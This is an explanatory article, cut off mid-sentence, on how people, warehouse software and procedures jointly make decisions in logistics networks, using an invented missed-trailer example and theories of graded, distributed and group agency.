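# Distributed decision-making by people and algorithms in logistics networks

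## Logistics networks and the people, software and procedures that run them

A logistics network is the set of linked sites, vehicles, software, people and firms that store goods and move them to where customers want them. Seaports, warehouses, lorry fleets and parcel depots all belong to such networks, and several companies may handle a single purchase. Usually no one directs the whole journey. Programs recommend or select options, workers follow the recommendations or depart from them, and some options are ruled out by written procedures or by physical limits such as the size of a trailer or the length of a road. A component of the network is any part that contributes to a result, whether it is a person, a program, a machine, a procedure or a physical limit.

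Warehouse software comes in layers. India Shipping News' *Mecalux included for the fifth time in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* describes warehouse systems sold by the Barcelona company Mecalux: a management system that covers everything from receiving to shipping, an execution system that runs the day's operations, and a control system that directs the machines. Other programs forecast demand, plan labour and work out delivery routes, according to an analysis by the research firm Gartner in MHL News' *Warehouses Moving to Operational Deployment of AI*. Some software plans for several warehouses at once. For example, MIT CTL (2026), the Center for Transportation & Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a simulator, built with Mecalux, that recommends how much stock each warehouse should hold and when to replenish it.

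All of these programs depend on a world model, a component's current record or estimate of where things are and what state they are in. People also have world models, which often differ from the software's.

### An invented order that misses its trailer

The following example, including its times and figures, is invented. At 16:40 on a Tuesday, a customer orders a kettle and a toaster, and the retailer promises on its website to deliver them on Wednesday. The table lists the arrangements that apply to all of this retailer's orders.

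| Step | What the software computes | What a person can change | What the procedure requires | What physical limits allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery promise | Earliest date, from recorded stock and the trailer timetable | The customer picks a date; a planner can move the 17:00 cut-off for next-day orders | The retailer treats a date, once shown, as binding | A two-hour drive from warehouse to depot |
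| Stock allocation | The cheapest warehouse that can keep the promise | A stock controller can switch warehouses until picking starts | The controller must approve any order split between warehouses | Only goods that are really on the shelf |
| Picking | Batches of orders and a walking route | The picker can reorder the route or report an item missing | A scan of every item | Walking speed and cart space |
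| Packing | Box size, order of the queue, number of packers | A packer can go one box size up; a supervisor can cancel a staff move within two minutes | A scan and a label for every box | About 40 boxes per packer per hour |
| Trailer loading | A load list, from the recommended box sizes | The loader chooses how to stack | Doors close at 19:25 for a 19:30 departure; only the regional transport desk can hold a trailer, and only for 20 parcels or more | The trailer's usable volume |
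| Routing to the door | Which van, and the order of its stops | The driver can reorder stops | A photograph or signature; legal limits on driving hours | Van space and traffic |

The first steps go as planned. The allocation program finds and reserves both items at a warehouse whose last trailer of the day to the customer's depot leaves at 19:30. A picker collects them, and at 18:15 they join the packing queue behind 160 other orders. At 40 boxes an hour each, the five packers at work would clear those orders in 48 minutes.

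Just then, lorries are queuing at the inbound doors. A labour-balancing program, similar to one Amazon runs, compares the queues across the building and moves one of the five packers to unloading. The shift supervisor has two minutes to cancel the move but is busy with a jammed conveyor, so it goes ahead. The remaining four packers need a full hour to pack the same 160 orders.

At 18:50 one of the four is packing somebody else's order. Her screen shows a 40-litre box, but she takes a 60-litre one because the items fit without rearranging. Researchers have studied the same habit among packers at Alibaba. Her choice is an override, a human choice that replaces an algorithm's recommendation. The procedure lets her go one size up, so the choice is also within her discretion, the room a person has to depart from a system's recommendation. But the load list was based on the 40-litre box and left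 only ten litres to spare.

The trailer also takes boxes from a second packing line, for bulky goods, which keeps its usual pace all evening. The kettle and toaster reach the dock at 19:20 in a 35-litre box. By then every other parcel on the list is aboard, and only 25 litres of space remain. The loader could make room by restacking the last rows, but that takes fifteen minutes and the doors close in five. The dock supervisor would gladly wait but lacks decision authority, which is the right, fixed by rule or design, to have one's choice carried out. The transport desk can hold the trailer, but not for a single parcel, so it leaves on time. The parcel follows on the 05:30 trailer, arrives half an hour after Wednesday's vans have left, and reaches the customer on Thursday at 11:15.

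The parcel did not leave on Tuesday evening, although nobody broke a rule and no program malfunctioned. It would have left if any one of these events had not happened. With five packers, it would have reached the dock at 19:08, when the trailer still had more than a cubic metre free, and a box from the bulky line would have been left behind instead. If the other order had been packed in the recommended box, 45 litres would have been free at 19:20. A ten-minute hold would have given the loader time to restack.

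### Socio-technical systems

A warehouse like this one is a socio-technical system: its results depend jointly on people, technology and the organisation of work. The idea came from British coal mines. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in 1949 the newly nationalised industry's output was failing to keep pace with mechanisation. Men were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent among those who stayed. Eric Trist worked at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, where Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was a trainee. Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a seam where small groups swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with very little supervision. The seam had few accidents and high output.

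Trist and Bamforth's 1951 study, summarised in *The Designers' Perspective on Autonomous Mining Systems and Sociotechnology* (Lund, Johansson and Lööw, 2024), examined the more usual arrangement, the mechanised "longwall" method. Under the older hand methods, small groups with their own leaders had learned the whole cycle of getting coal. The longwall method replaced them with teams of 40 to 50 men spread over three shifts. Each man had a narrow task and none had a view of the whole operation, and productivity suffered. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depend on how well the people and the equipment fit each other, so the organisation has to be designed along with the machinery rather than left to follow from it.

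A later Tavistock comparison supports this claim better than the original study could. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two coal faces in the same seam that used the same cutting technology and had crews of 38 and 41 men. On one, management had split the crew into 14 groups, each with a single main task and its own pay. On the other, the men formed one group, shared the pay equally and rotated through the tasks. The split crew spent 32 per cent of its time on work that did not advance the cycle, including 25 per cent on work that one group had created for another. Fillers, for instance, left an average of 11 per cent of the coal for the next shift to clear. On the shared face, such work took less than one per cent of the crew's time. The shared face produced 95 per cent of its potential yield, and the split face 67 per cent.

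Two faces are a small sample, and the 67 per cent figure is not adjusted for the split face's worse haulage. The made work is harder to dismiss, because it resulted from how tasks were divided and how each group was paid. Similarly, the packer who uses the 60-litre box saves a few seconds but creates a problem at the loading dock, where she does not work.

Machinery can still limit how work can be organised. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, found that miners' groups kept their autonomy as pay systems changed and several new technologies arrived, but lost it when full automation was combined with surveillance systems that let management see their work.

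The term "socio-technical" has broadened since 1951. Lund and colleagues apply it to every system that mixes people and technology, which includes nearly any modern workplace. Calling a warehouse socio-technical therefore explains little without an account of which people, machines and rules acted on one another, and how.

### Decisions, actions and outcomes

A decision is the selection of one option from several available. An action is what a component then does, and an outcome is what follows, whether or not anyone selected it. These differed throughout the kettle's journey. The retailer's system selected Wednesday for delivery, but the kettle arrived on Thursday, although nobody had decided to deliver it late. The loader who shut the trailer doors at 19:25 performed an action but had almost nothing to decide, because a manager had made that decision months earlier by writing the departure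 rule.

Decision-making is centralised when one component decides for the others, using information from all of them. The allocation program, for example, holds the stock records of every warehouse and assigns each order to a warehouse, so its choices can be no better than those records. Decision-making is decentralised when several components each decide their own part. For example, each packer chooses a box for the order in hand, seeing the goods but not the trailer.

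A distributed decision is a choice that several components make together and none makes alone. One example is the choice of which parcels travelled on the 19:30 trailer. The labour-balancing program changed the arrival times of the parcels on the proposed load list, the packer's box used up the spare room, and the departure rule left no time to restack. The choice of the 60-litre box can be traced to one component, but no single component chose to leave the kettle behind.

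A sceptic could object that this stretches the word "decision", and that there were only some small individual decisions, a full trailer and a result. The objection has some force, since nobody ever considered the final set of parcels as an option. But the warehouse has a standing process for sorting parcels into those that go tonight and those that wait, and that process did sort them. What a real decision requires beyond sorting is a philosophical question that can't be settled from this example alone.

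### People in, on and out of the loop

Engineers and managers describe human supervision of a program by the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, selects an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts within limits while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop individual actions as they happen, although people may have set the system's limits beforehand and may inspect the results later.

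The terms apply to particular functions, so one building can contain all three arrangements. In the invented warehouse, the stock controller must approve splitting an order between two sites and is therefore in the loop. Reserving a kettle happens in a fraction of a second with nobody watching, so people are out of the loop. The labour-balancing program nominally has a human on the loop, but the supervisor who could have cancelled the move was bent over a conveyor during the two minutes when it mattered.

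### How far firms have delegated

*The state of generative and agentic AI in warehouse operations*, published in November 2026, is the most recent large survey on the question. MIT's Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab and Mecalux surveyed nearly 2,000 supply-chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026). Agentic AI here means software that carries out multi-step tasks with some freedom in how it does them.

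Respondents described particular uses of such agents in their own organisations. The trade outlet MHL News gives the shares of those uses in which the agent makes a given kind of decision without human approval:

| Kind of decision | Share of agentic uses |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Commitments to customers | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

These figures are shares of uses, so they do not mean that half of all firms let agents move stock unsupervised. Firms delegate most where a mistake seems likely to stay inside the building, and least where it would bind them to a customer or cost money directly. But a mistaken stock movement or record correction can still break a promise to a customer several steps later. The most common form of oversight was a human on the loop.

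MHL News reports that 57 per cent of organisations think AI will, by 2028, "make or execute" on its own more than a quarter of the day-to-day decisions in their warehouses. Among those that have fully integrated AI, the figure is 70 per cent. "Make or execute" includes carrying out decisions made by people, such as sending a robot to the shelf a planner chose, so a firm could pass the one-quarter mark largely through such actions.

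These findings rest on what respondents reported and expect, not on counts of decisions in warehouse logs. About three in four of the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Respondents saw at least moderate improvement in 81 per cent of agentic uses, but only 36 per cent had significant gains that were measured and documented. Mecalux also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells warehouse systems. Merkur's *Mecalux scales up its tech stack to drive AI agents* (2026) contains the company's May announcement that it was expanding its computing platform to put AI agents into its software.

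MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports on a second survey, by the consultancy Capgemini, of 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries. Only 22 per cent of organisations had piloted or implemented agents in their supply chains, whereas 56 per cent in the MIT and Mecalux survey reported agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration. The surveys had different respondents, and the MIT and Mecalux survey was about warehouses rather than supply chains, but a gap that wide suggests that adoption figures depend heavily on what respondents count as an agent. In the Capgemini survey, 25 per cent of respondents expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37 per cent in 2025, and 84 per cent said that people must keep the authority to validate what AI decides.

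## What it takes for a person or a machine to act

Whether the labour-balancing program acted when it moved a packer to the unloading doors depends on what acting requires. Sociologists and philosophers have traditionally answered that it requires an intention. On this view, the packer who took the bigger box acted, because she did it for a reason. A program has no reasons of its own, so it only operates, and saying that it "acts" is either a figure of speech or a mistake. In *Technik und Handeln*, the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarize this position in the slogan that people act and machines only function.

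At the other extreme, Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, called anything that makes a difference to what happens an "actant", whether or not it has a mind. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and a heavy weight on a hotel key makes guests more likely to hand it in, as the manager has asked. Latour therefore described people and things in the same terms, an approach known as symmetry. This approach stops an investigator from assuming that a trailer's doors matter less than the loader who shuts them. But "actant" then applies to both a speed bump and a program that compares queues. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer object that Latour's vocabulary cannot distinguish causing a change from being able to do something else instead.

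They propose a third position, graded agency, in which acting comes in levels. They ask how much agency a component shows in a given situation, whatever the component is made of.

### Three levels and five kinds of machine

The levels are based on three features of human action listed by the British sociologist Anthony Giddens. An actor changes the course of events, could have done otherwise, and can usually explain the action when asked. Giddens treated these as aspects of a single concept, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer arrange them as levels because behaviour can count as action in situations where not all three matter. Each level adds a requirement to the one below it, and behaviour can meet each level to a greater or lesser degree.

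| Level | What it requires | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Behaviour that changes something | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation of what others do |
| Contingency | Also the ability to do otherwise | Choosing from a few preset options | Generating new options |
| Intentionality | Also the use of words such as "want" and "believe" to steer or interpret the behaviour | Other people ascribe simple dispositions | Complex intentional terms guide and coordinate the behaviour |

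A bank clerk and a cash machine hand over the same notes, so they do not differ at the level of causality. If the customer suddenly wants a smaller sum in small notes, the clerk can adjust, while a simple machine continues with its program. A machine that offers a choice of notes reaches the level of contingency, but only to a low degree.

People do not always act at the top level either. Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, suggests that only about five per cent of what people do involves reflected intentions, and that the rest is routine or follows practical reasons they could mostly give if asked. He describes no measurement behind the figure, but the point fits repetitive work such as scanning parcels.

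The definition of the third level is odd because it doesn't require consciousness, only that intentional vocabulary helps to steer or interpret the behaviour. A chess program cannot literally want to win, but its opponent can predict its moves by supposing that it does. In "belief-desire-intention" software agents, those words also define how the algorithms work. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer defend the definition by pointing out that we infer other people's intentions from outward signs too. That is true of how we find out about intentions, but a traditionalist can accept it and still hold that the packer has intentions and the chess program has none.

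For technical objects alone, Rammert offers a finer scale of five steps, which he illustrates with brakes. A purely mechanical brake is passive, since something outside it supplies all the movement. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and adding a feedback instrument makes it re-active. The brakes of high-speed trains are pro-active because they monitor the state of the train and start braking without a command. If the brakes on different wheels also exchange data and coordinate, the system is co-operative.

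He then concedes that for the first two steps, and perhaps the third, talk of agency adds no new insight and the ordinary vocabulary of mechanics is enough. Talk of agency becomes useful only when the parts can behave in more than one way, adjust to one another or to their surroundings, and seek information to choose what to do. This undermines most of Latour's symmetry, because the speed bump and the hotel key are at the bottom of the scale.

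Rammert also distinguishes relations by who or what takes part in them. Interaction is between people, as when a dock supervisor phones the transport desk. Intra-activity is between technical objects, as when packing software passes its recommended box sizes to the program that draws up the load list. Interactivity is between people and objects, as with the packer and her screen. In the missed-trailer example, the packer did not follow the screen's recommendation, which invalidated a calculation that one program had passed to another. An investigator who studied only conversations among the staff would not have found the problem.

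### Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?

Rammert tests the idea on an Airbus carrying some 200 tourists to Tenerife. Who or what is flying them there? He lists the candidates:

| Kind | On board | On the ground | In the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and organisations | Pilot, co-pilot, radio operator | Air traffic controller, tourist office | The airline, the aviation industry |
| Machines | Engines, rudder, elevator, radio set | Radar, booking machine | Aircraft technology, the air traffic system |
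| Programs, signals and plans | Autopilot, navigation system and charts, radio codes | Software for radar and for reservations | Plans for research and for infrastructure |

The obvious answer to who flies a passenger plane is the pilot, who knows the goal, can intervene, and would be held responsible. But accident investigations have shown that what pilots, co-pilots and controllers say to one another can decide whether two planes collide, so perhaps the team is flying, or a group spread between the cockpit and the ground. None of these people planned the flight, though. The airline set the route and departure time, and it needed enough paying passengers to make the trip worthwhile.

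An engineer would start from the machines, since nobody flies without lift and propulsion. For most of the journey the autopilot measures and corrects height, speed and direction, and an automatic landing system sometimes restricts what the pilot can do. Rammert concludes that the unit that acts is the whole mixed ensemble. His argument can be laid out in steps:

1. Flying tourists to Tenerife consists of many activities, such as steering, navigating, directing traffic and selling seats.
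2. No single component carries out all of them. People, machines and programs each carry out some.
3. Some of the programs select among options as conditions change, as the autopilot does when it corrects the course.
4. Whatever contributes to an action by selecting among options shares in the acting.
5. So the agency is distributed: the flight is the action of people, machines and programs together.

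The claim that the work is divided is hard to dispute. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer note that flight recorders and damages suits lead investigators to attribute shares of an accident to software, engines, maintenance and air traffic control, a much finer division than "human error" or "technical failure" suggests. But something can help cause a flight to go as it does without helping to fly the plane. A tailwind can bring the plane in twenty minutes early, and nobody thinks the wind helped to fly it. The argument therefore depends on the claim that selecting among options is enough to count as acting.

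Even if it is enough, the conclusion is too broad. A jet engine on its own selects nothing, and Rammert concedes that describing it in terms of agency adds nothing to an account of it. He replies that the case changes once programs connect engines, rudders and radios into one self-correcting system. But that makes only the connected system a candidate for acting, not the engine itself.

### Are machines only tools?

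A defender of the traditional view can challenge the argument's weakest point, the claim that the autopilot "selects" a correction. On this view, it selects one only in the sense that a rule produces one. Engineers wrote the rule, the airline planned the route and the pilot switched the system on. They made the decisions, and the autopilot is a tool for carrying them out, like a carpenter's hammer.

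Serving someone else's purposes doesn't disqualify a machine from acting. Rammert compares software agents to business agents, who are bound to a client's aims but free to choose the means. A courier who takes the ring road to deliver a stranger's parcel is acting, although the purpose is the stranger's. Those who think machines can't act will answer that the courier understands the purpose, could refuse the job and would have reasons either way. None of this is true of an autopilot. The two sides still disagree about whether selecting without having reasons counts as acting, and no experiment will settle that, because they agree about what the autopilot does.

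The tool objection fails, though, if it implies that a person made each selection. The engineers who wrote the labour-balancing program did not know about that Tuesday's queue of 160 orders. The manager who installed it set priorities for ordinary evenings, and the supervisor was busy with a conveyor. Although people decided that a program would allocate the packers, nobody decided to move this packer at 18:15. To explain why she left the line, one has to look at how the program compared the queues.

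This gives the program a modest kind of agency. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, observes that many ethicists go further and attribute an independent form of agency to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which leads some of them to worry about harms for which nobody is responsible. A program can select among options without being independent of the people who built it and run it. (Who deserves blame is a matter for a later section.)

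In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) write about automation in therapy. They argue that agency emerges from the relations between people and machines rather than belonging to separate components, and they call the result co-agency. Their account does not rely on the disputed inference from contributing to acting. But it makes it harder to say what the packer did and what the software did, which a warehouse often needs to know after a missed trailer.

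### Experiments with people and programs

Weyer and Fink (2011), in *Autonomous Technology as a Challenge to the Sociological Theory of Action*, tried to make the dispute empirical. They started from Latour's claims but built their model on the work of the sociologist Hartmut Esser, who explains social outcomes by the situations people face, the choices they make and how those choices combine. Weyer and Fink extended this scheme to hybrid systems, in which human actors and non-human agents both contribute to the result. They tested it in a driving experiment where participants had to cooperate with simulated driver-assistance systems.

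The participants attributed agency to the assistance systems and described the relationship as symmetrical. They also tended to give the systems responsibility for achieving certain objectives, although the rules of the game divided responsibility equally between person and machine. This is good evidence that people treat such systems as partners, but weaker evidence that the systems are partners, because the participants' sense of who was responsible differed from the division set by the rules.

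The INKA project at two Berlin universities measured results rather than impressions. Its researchers, including Rammert, built software agents that negotiate hospital shift swaps, and then let people join in. *Agents Enacting Social Roles* (Meister, Urbig and colleagues, 2003) sets out their plan, in which hospital staff would sit at separate computers and not know which of their partners were human.

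In *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings* (Meister, Schröter and colleagues, 2007), people and software agents negotiated shift swaps. Each played one of six roles taken from fieldwork, such as the "family type", who wants money and resists compromise, or the "team type", who compromises readily. A software agent chose a shift to get rid of, then a partner, then an offer, and used numerical thresholds to decide when to accept a swap or break off negotiations. People made the same kinds of choice through an interface that showed them the same information. The researchers slowed the software down so that its speed would not reveal which negotiators were software.

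They scored every group from 0 to 10. Satisfaction (S) was the average share of their wishes for free time that members achieved, and frustration (F) was the average share of their negotiations that failed, both put on a ten-point scale. The overall score was 0.8 × S + 0.2 × (10 − F), so a group with a satisfaction of 8 and a frustration of 4 would score 7.6. The mean scores were as follows:

| Roles in the group | Software only | People and software | People only |
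|---|---|---|---|
| One role throughout | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 |
| Several roles in equal groups | 6.80 | 8.02 | 8.45 |
| Groups plus an outsider | 6.87 | 8.19 | 8.29 |
| All six roles | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 |
| All settings | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 |

Groups made up only of people did best, although the researchers had expected mixed groups of people and software to do so, on the theory that differences between negotiators open up more possible swaps. Mixed groups did better only when all six roles were present, and then by just 0.07. The researchers' explanation, which fits the idea that contingency has degrees, is that the software agents followed thresholds calculated by formula and could not learn, while the people interpreted their roles loosely, waited for good offers, courted particular partners and explored how the others behaved.

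The numbers are not very reliable, however. Few settings were all-human, and those happened to use roles that did well anyway. The researchers discarded settings in which participants strayed from their roles. Scores varied between runs of the same setting, and changes to the scoring formula strongly affected the results. When every negotiator was a family type, a human run and a mixed run both beat the best of 500 simulated software-only runs. This partly addresses the concern about roles, but there was only one human run and one mixed run.

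INKA found that replacing people with programs changes what a group achieves, even when everyone has the same information and formal options. This is a good reason to study mixed groups as wholes, but the scores cannot show whether the programs acted or were merely poor tools for negotiating, so a defender of the tool view could accept every figure in the table.

### Grading the missed trailer

Applied to the parcel that missed its trailer, the three levels give these grades:

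| Component | Level reached in the episode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer and jammed conveyor | Causality | They changed what others could do but had no options |
| Departure rule | Causality, high degree | It shapes the loading of every trailer, every evening |
| Allocation program | Contingency, low degree | It chose one warehouse from a fixed set |
| Labour-balancing program | Contingency, low degree | It could have left all five packers in place |
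| Load-list program | Contingency, low degree | It selected parcels using the recommended box sizes |
| Picker | Intentionality, mostly routine | He could have changed his route and explained why |
| Packer with the 60-litre box | Intentionality | She chose between two boxes and could say why |
| Loader | Causality or higher | He shut the doors on time, as an automatic door would have |
| Shift supervisor | Unclear | He could have cancelled the move but was busy elsewhere |
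| Dock supervisor | None | He wanted to wait, but his wish changed nothing |
| Transport desk | None | Its rule ruled out a hold for a single parcel |

The grades are most useful for preventing a repeat. A component on the level of causality has to be altered or replaced, so the firm needs a bigger trailer or a different departure rule. A component on the level of contingency may behave differently with other information or criteria. The labour-balancing program had no input for the 19:30 departure, and with one it might have kept the fifth packer on the line. The packer can respond to a reason, so she might well have rearranged the items and used the smaller box if someone had told her that the load list left only ten litres to spare.

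But a component's grade is a poor guide to its influence. The trailer reached only the level of causality, yet it set the limit that everything else depended on. The picker reached the level of intentionality but did nothing to delay the parcel. The dock supervisor also had a clear intention, but he gets no grade because his intention changed nothing. The shift supervisor is hard to grade for a different reason. Thürmel (2016), in *Exploring Social and Asocial Agency in Agent-Based Systems*, separates agency, the potential to act, from action, the exercise of that potential. The shift supervisor had the potential for two minutes and did not use it. His silence let the move go ahead, but a scale based on what components do has no obvious place for inaction.

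The loader's grade depends on the question being asked. He did only what a timer could have done if the question is when the doors closed, but if the question is whether the rule is sensible, it matters that he could have broken it and could explain why he did not. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer accept this and hold that the situation determines which level is relevant. A grade therefore describes a component's part in a particular episode, not a fixed property of the person or program. The grades also do not establish whether the warehouse as a whole acted, which the next section discusses.

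### Agents built on language models

Every program in the invented warehouse ranks low on the scale of contingency. Agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, are harder to place. A manager can give such an agent a goal in plain words, and the agent can write a plan, carry it out using other software and give a reason when asked. It ranks well up the scale because it can compose options that no programmer listed in advance.

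Whether a system reaches the third level depends on whether intentional vocabulary steers its behaviour. Suppose a language-model agent takes over the allocation of packers, and the manager writes "protect tonight's deliveries" one day and "clear the unloading queue first" the next. If the change of wording changes which packers the agent moves, the agent meets Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's requirement to more than a minimal degree. If instead the old numerical program still allocates the packers and a language model only writes messages explaining its choices to staff, the messages may sound just as thoughtful, but they don't affect the allocation. At most, people can use them to interpret what the program does.

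Even an agent steered by words may give a reason that doesn't match the process behind its choice. People do this too, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer quote the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that intentions are short-cut explanations good enough for everyday use. So by their criterion, some language-model agents already act on the third level. A traditionalist will reply that the agent means nothing by the words that steer it. This objection can't be answered with the criterion, which concerns how people and programs use intentional words and leaves out consciousness.

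## Whether an organisation or network can itself decide

"The warehouse decided to leave a parcel behind" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that the information behind the result was spread over many people, programs and records. A stronger claim is that the warehouse as a whole made a decision. The strongest is that the warehouse is an agent, with something like beliefs and aims. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. The levels of agency in the previous section grade the warehouse's parts, so they don't help here.

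### Information spread across a cockpit

The mildest claim is that people and their instruments can be treated as one system that stores and processes information, and it has the best support. Edwin Hutchins takes this approach, called distributed cognition, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, where he applies the methods of cognitive science to a cockpit instead of a single mind. His example is a routine task on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner.

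An airliner has to slow down to land, but at low speed its wings no longer produce enough lift. The crew therefore extends panels on the wings, called slats and flaps, in stages. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the plane's weight. Extending the panels too late risks a stall, and extending them too early strains them, so the crew needs the right speeds to hand:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display.
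2. That pilot opens a booklet at the card for that weight and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card for 122,000 pounds gives minimum speeds of 227 knots with nothing extended, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed, with the flaps at 40 degrees, is 128.
3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them.
4. Both pilots slide small markers, known as speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their own airspeed dials.
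5. Ten or fifteen minutes later, the plane slows and the needle nears a bug. The flying pilot calls out the next setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the flap handle.

Once the speed bugs are set, the pilots do not have to remember the number 227. They only have to see that the needle is close to a marker. The bugs are a lasting record that organises what the crew does later, and Hutchins calls this record the cockpit's memory. He rejects the usual description of speed bugs as memory aids because they do not improve the pilots' own memories.

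Some of the cockpit's abilities were unplanned. On the final approach, the pilots must stay within five knots of a target speed marked by another bug. The base of that bug happens to be about ten knots wide, so a pilot can tell that the speed is acceptable if the needle points at any part of it. The engineers had chosen the width to keep the bug from covering more than one large mark on the scale.

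Having several copies of the speeds also makes errors easier to catch. Before landing, both pilots compare their bugs with the card and with each other's dial. The warehouse in the missed-trailer example had no equivalent check to compare the box the packer used with the size on the load list.

Hutchins based his account on an airline's operations manual and on more than 100 flights as an observer, though he describes a stylised landing rather than a particular one. These sources are good evidence of where information is held in a cockpit, but they don't show that the cockpit decides anything. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh define a cognitive process by how its elements work together, wherever those elements are. By that definition, a retailer, a haulier and a depot that pass on a parcel's details are processing information together even if they have no common plan. Distributed cognition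 therefore occurs nearly everywhere in a logistics network, including where nobody would say that a joint decision was being made.

### When one person's act becomes the company's decision

The philosopher Peter French argued that companies do make decisions, because they have what he called a corporate internal decision structure. According to Youngstown State University's lecture slides on French, this structure consists of a chart of the posts and levels of power in the company and a set of rules for recognising when a choice made at one of those posts is the company's own.

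Suppose 25 parcels are running late and a clerk at the regional transport desk presses a button to hold the trailer. This counts as the company's decision because its rules give that desk the power to hold a trailer for 20 or more parcels. If the dock supervisor blocks the trailer with a forklift instead, it waits just as long, but the company has not decided to hold it, because its rules do not give the supervisor that power.

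French's account can be extended to programs. No person chose to move the fifth packer to unloading, but a warehouse rule turned the labour-balancing program's selection into an instruction unless the shift supervisor cancelled it. On this reading, the company decided to move the packer, and the supervisor's silence contributed to the decision because it counted as consent under the rule.

The philosopher John Danley objected that a company's official structure does not reflect how it really makes decisions, according to Youngstown State University's slides on his reply to French. This objection has some force in warehouses. If supervisors regularly phone a friend at the transport desk to have trailers held for five parcels, the written minimum of 20 is a poor guide to what the company does. French's defenders could answer that the phone call has become the real rule, and that seems right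 as long as staff treat the call as settling the matter. The answer is less convincing when the result comes from habit, or from a setting that nobody remembers choosing, because then nobody recognises it as a decision.

### From decisions to agency

A company that turned coin tosses into policy would make decisions in French's sense, but with no aim behind them. The philosopher Christian List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, building on his earlier work with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for an intentional agent:

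- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

A dispatch system seems to qualify as an agent because it has records of parcels and trailers, a target for on-time departures and the means to release a trailer. But a thermostat arguably qualifies too, since it has a temperature reading, a set temperature and a switch. List accepts that agents range from simple to complex, and suggests that some limited AI systems are best viewed as advanced tools.

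He also uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether treating something as an agent helps to explain and predict what it does. Dennett holds that being an agent simply means passing this test, while List regards passing only as good evidence that the three conditions hold. In List's view, firms and states pass, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not. Workers on strike cooperate and may share an intention, but List still treats only the individual strikers as agents.

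List then compares organisations with AI, arguing that if agency depends on how a system works and not on what it consists of, a company can be a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. He admits the comparison is imperfect. A group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes at the time, because the members make up the group, whereas an AI system's designers only help to cause what it does, and it may later run without them.

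A dispatch system that combines people and programs falls between these cases, since its verdict depends partly on what a supervisor thinks and partly on program outputs that don't express anyone's view. Researchers now study such mixtures in their own right. The programme of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's July workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), includes a talk on whether a mixed group of humans and AI can be blameworthy and another on organisational structure as a form of AI technology.

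### One set of reports, two verdicts

The best-known argument that a group's view can differ from its members' views is logical. In an invented example, a trailer leaves only if its load is complete and its unloading slot at the depot is open. Three components report on these conditions. The load-list program has a scan for every parcel and a timetable that shows an open slot. The dock supervisor saw the last parcel go aboard, but a driver has told him that the depot is full. The transport desk clerk sees an open slot on the booking page but knows that one more cage of parcels is on its way.

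| Component | Load complete? | Slot open? | Release the trailer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-list program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dock supervisor | Yes | No | No |
| Transport desk | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The trailer stays if the dispatch software counts the votes in the last column, but it leaves if the software counts the votes on each condition and then applies the rule, because both conditions pass by two to one. Every component is consistent, and the reports are the same under both counting methods.

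The two majorities overlap in only one component, the program. If each of *k* conditions is accepted by a share *m* of a group, then at least 1 − *k*(1 − *m*) of the group accepts them all, because at most *k*(1 − *m*) rejects one or more. When *m* = 2/3, this minimum is a third of the group for two conditions, which here is one component, and zero for three conditions.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who are considering whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work and two think the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group decided by majority vote on each condition, it would adopt a plan that every member rejects.

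A group that follows its majority on every question risks contradicting itself, and staying consistent sometimes means overruling a majority. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit call the general version the discursive dilemma.

None of the three components in the dispatch example chose the counting method. An engineer may have set it a year earlier or left a default in place. Someone who knew only what the program, the supervisor and the clerk had reported could not say whether the trailer would leave, because with these reports the outcome depends on the counting method. Neither method is obviously right. If the conditions are counted, the trailer leaves even though two of the three would have kept it back. If the conclusions are counted, it stays at the dock even though a majority accepts each condition for its release.

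A cleverer procedure would not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four modest requirements at once. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets them out, and they translate to the dispatch system as follows:

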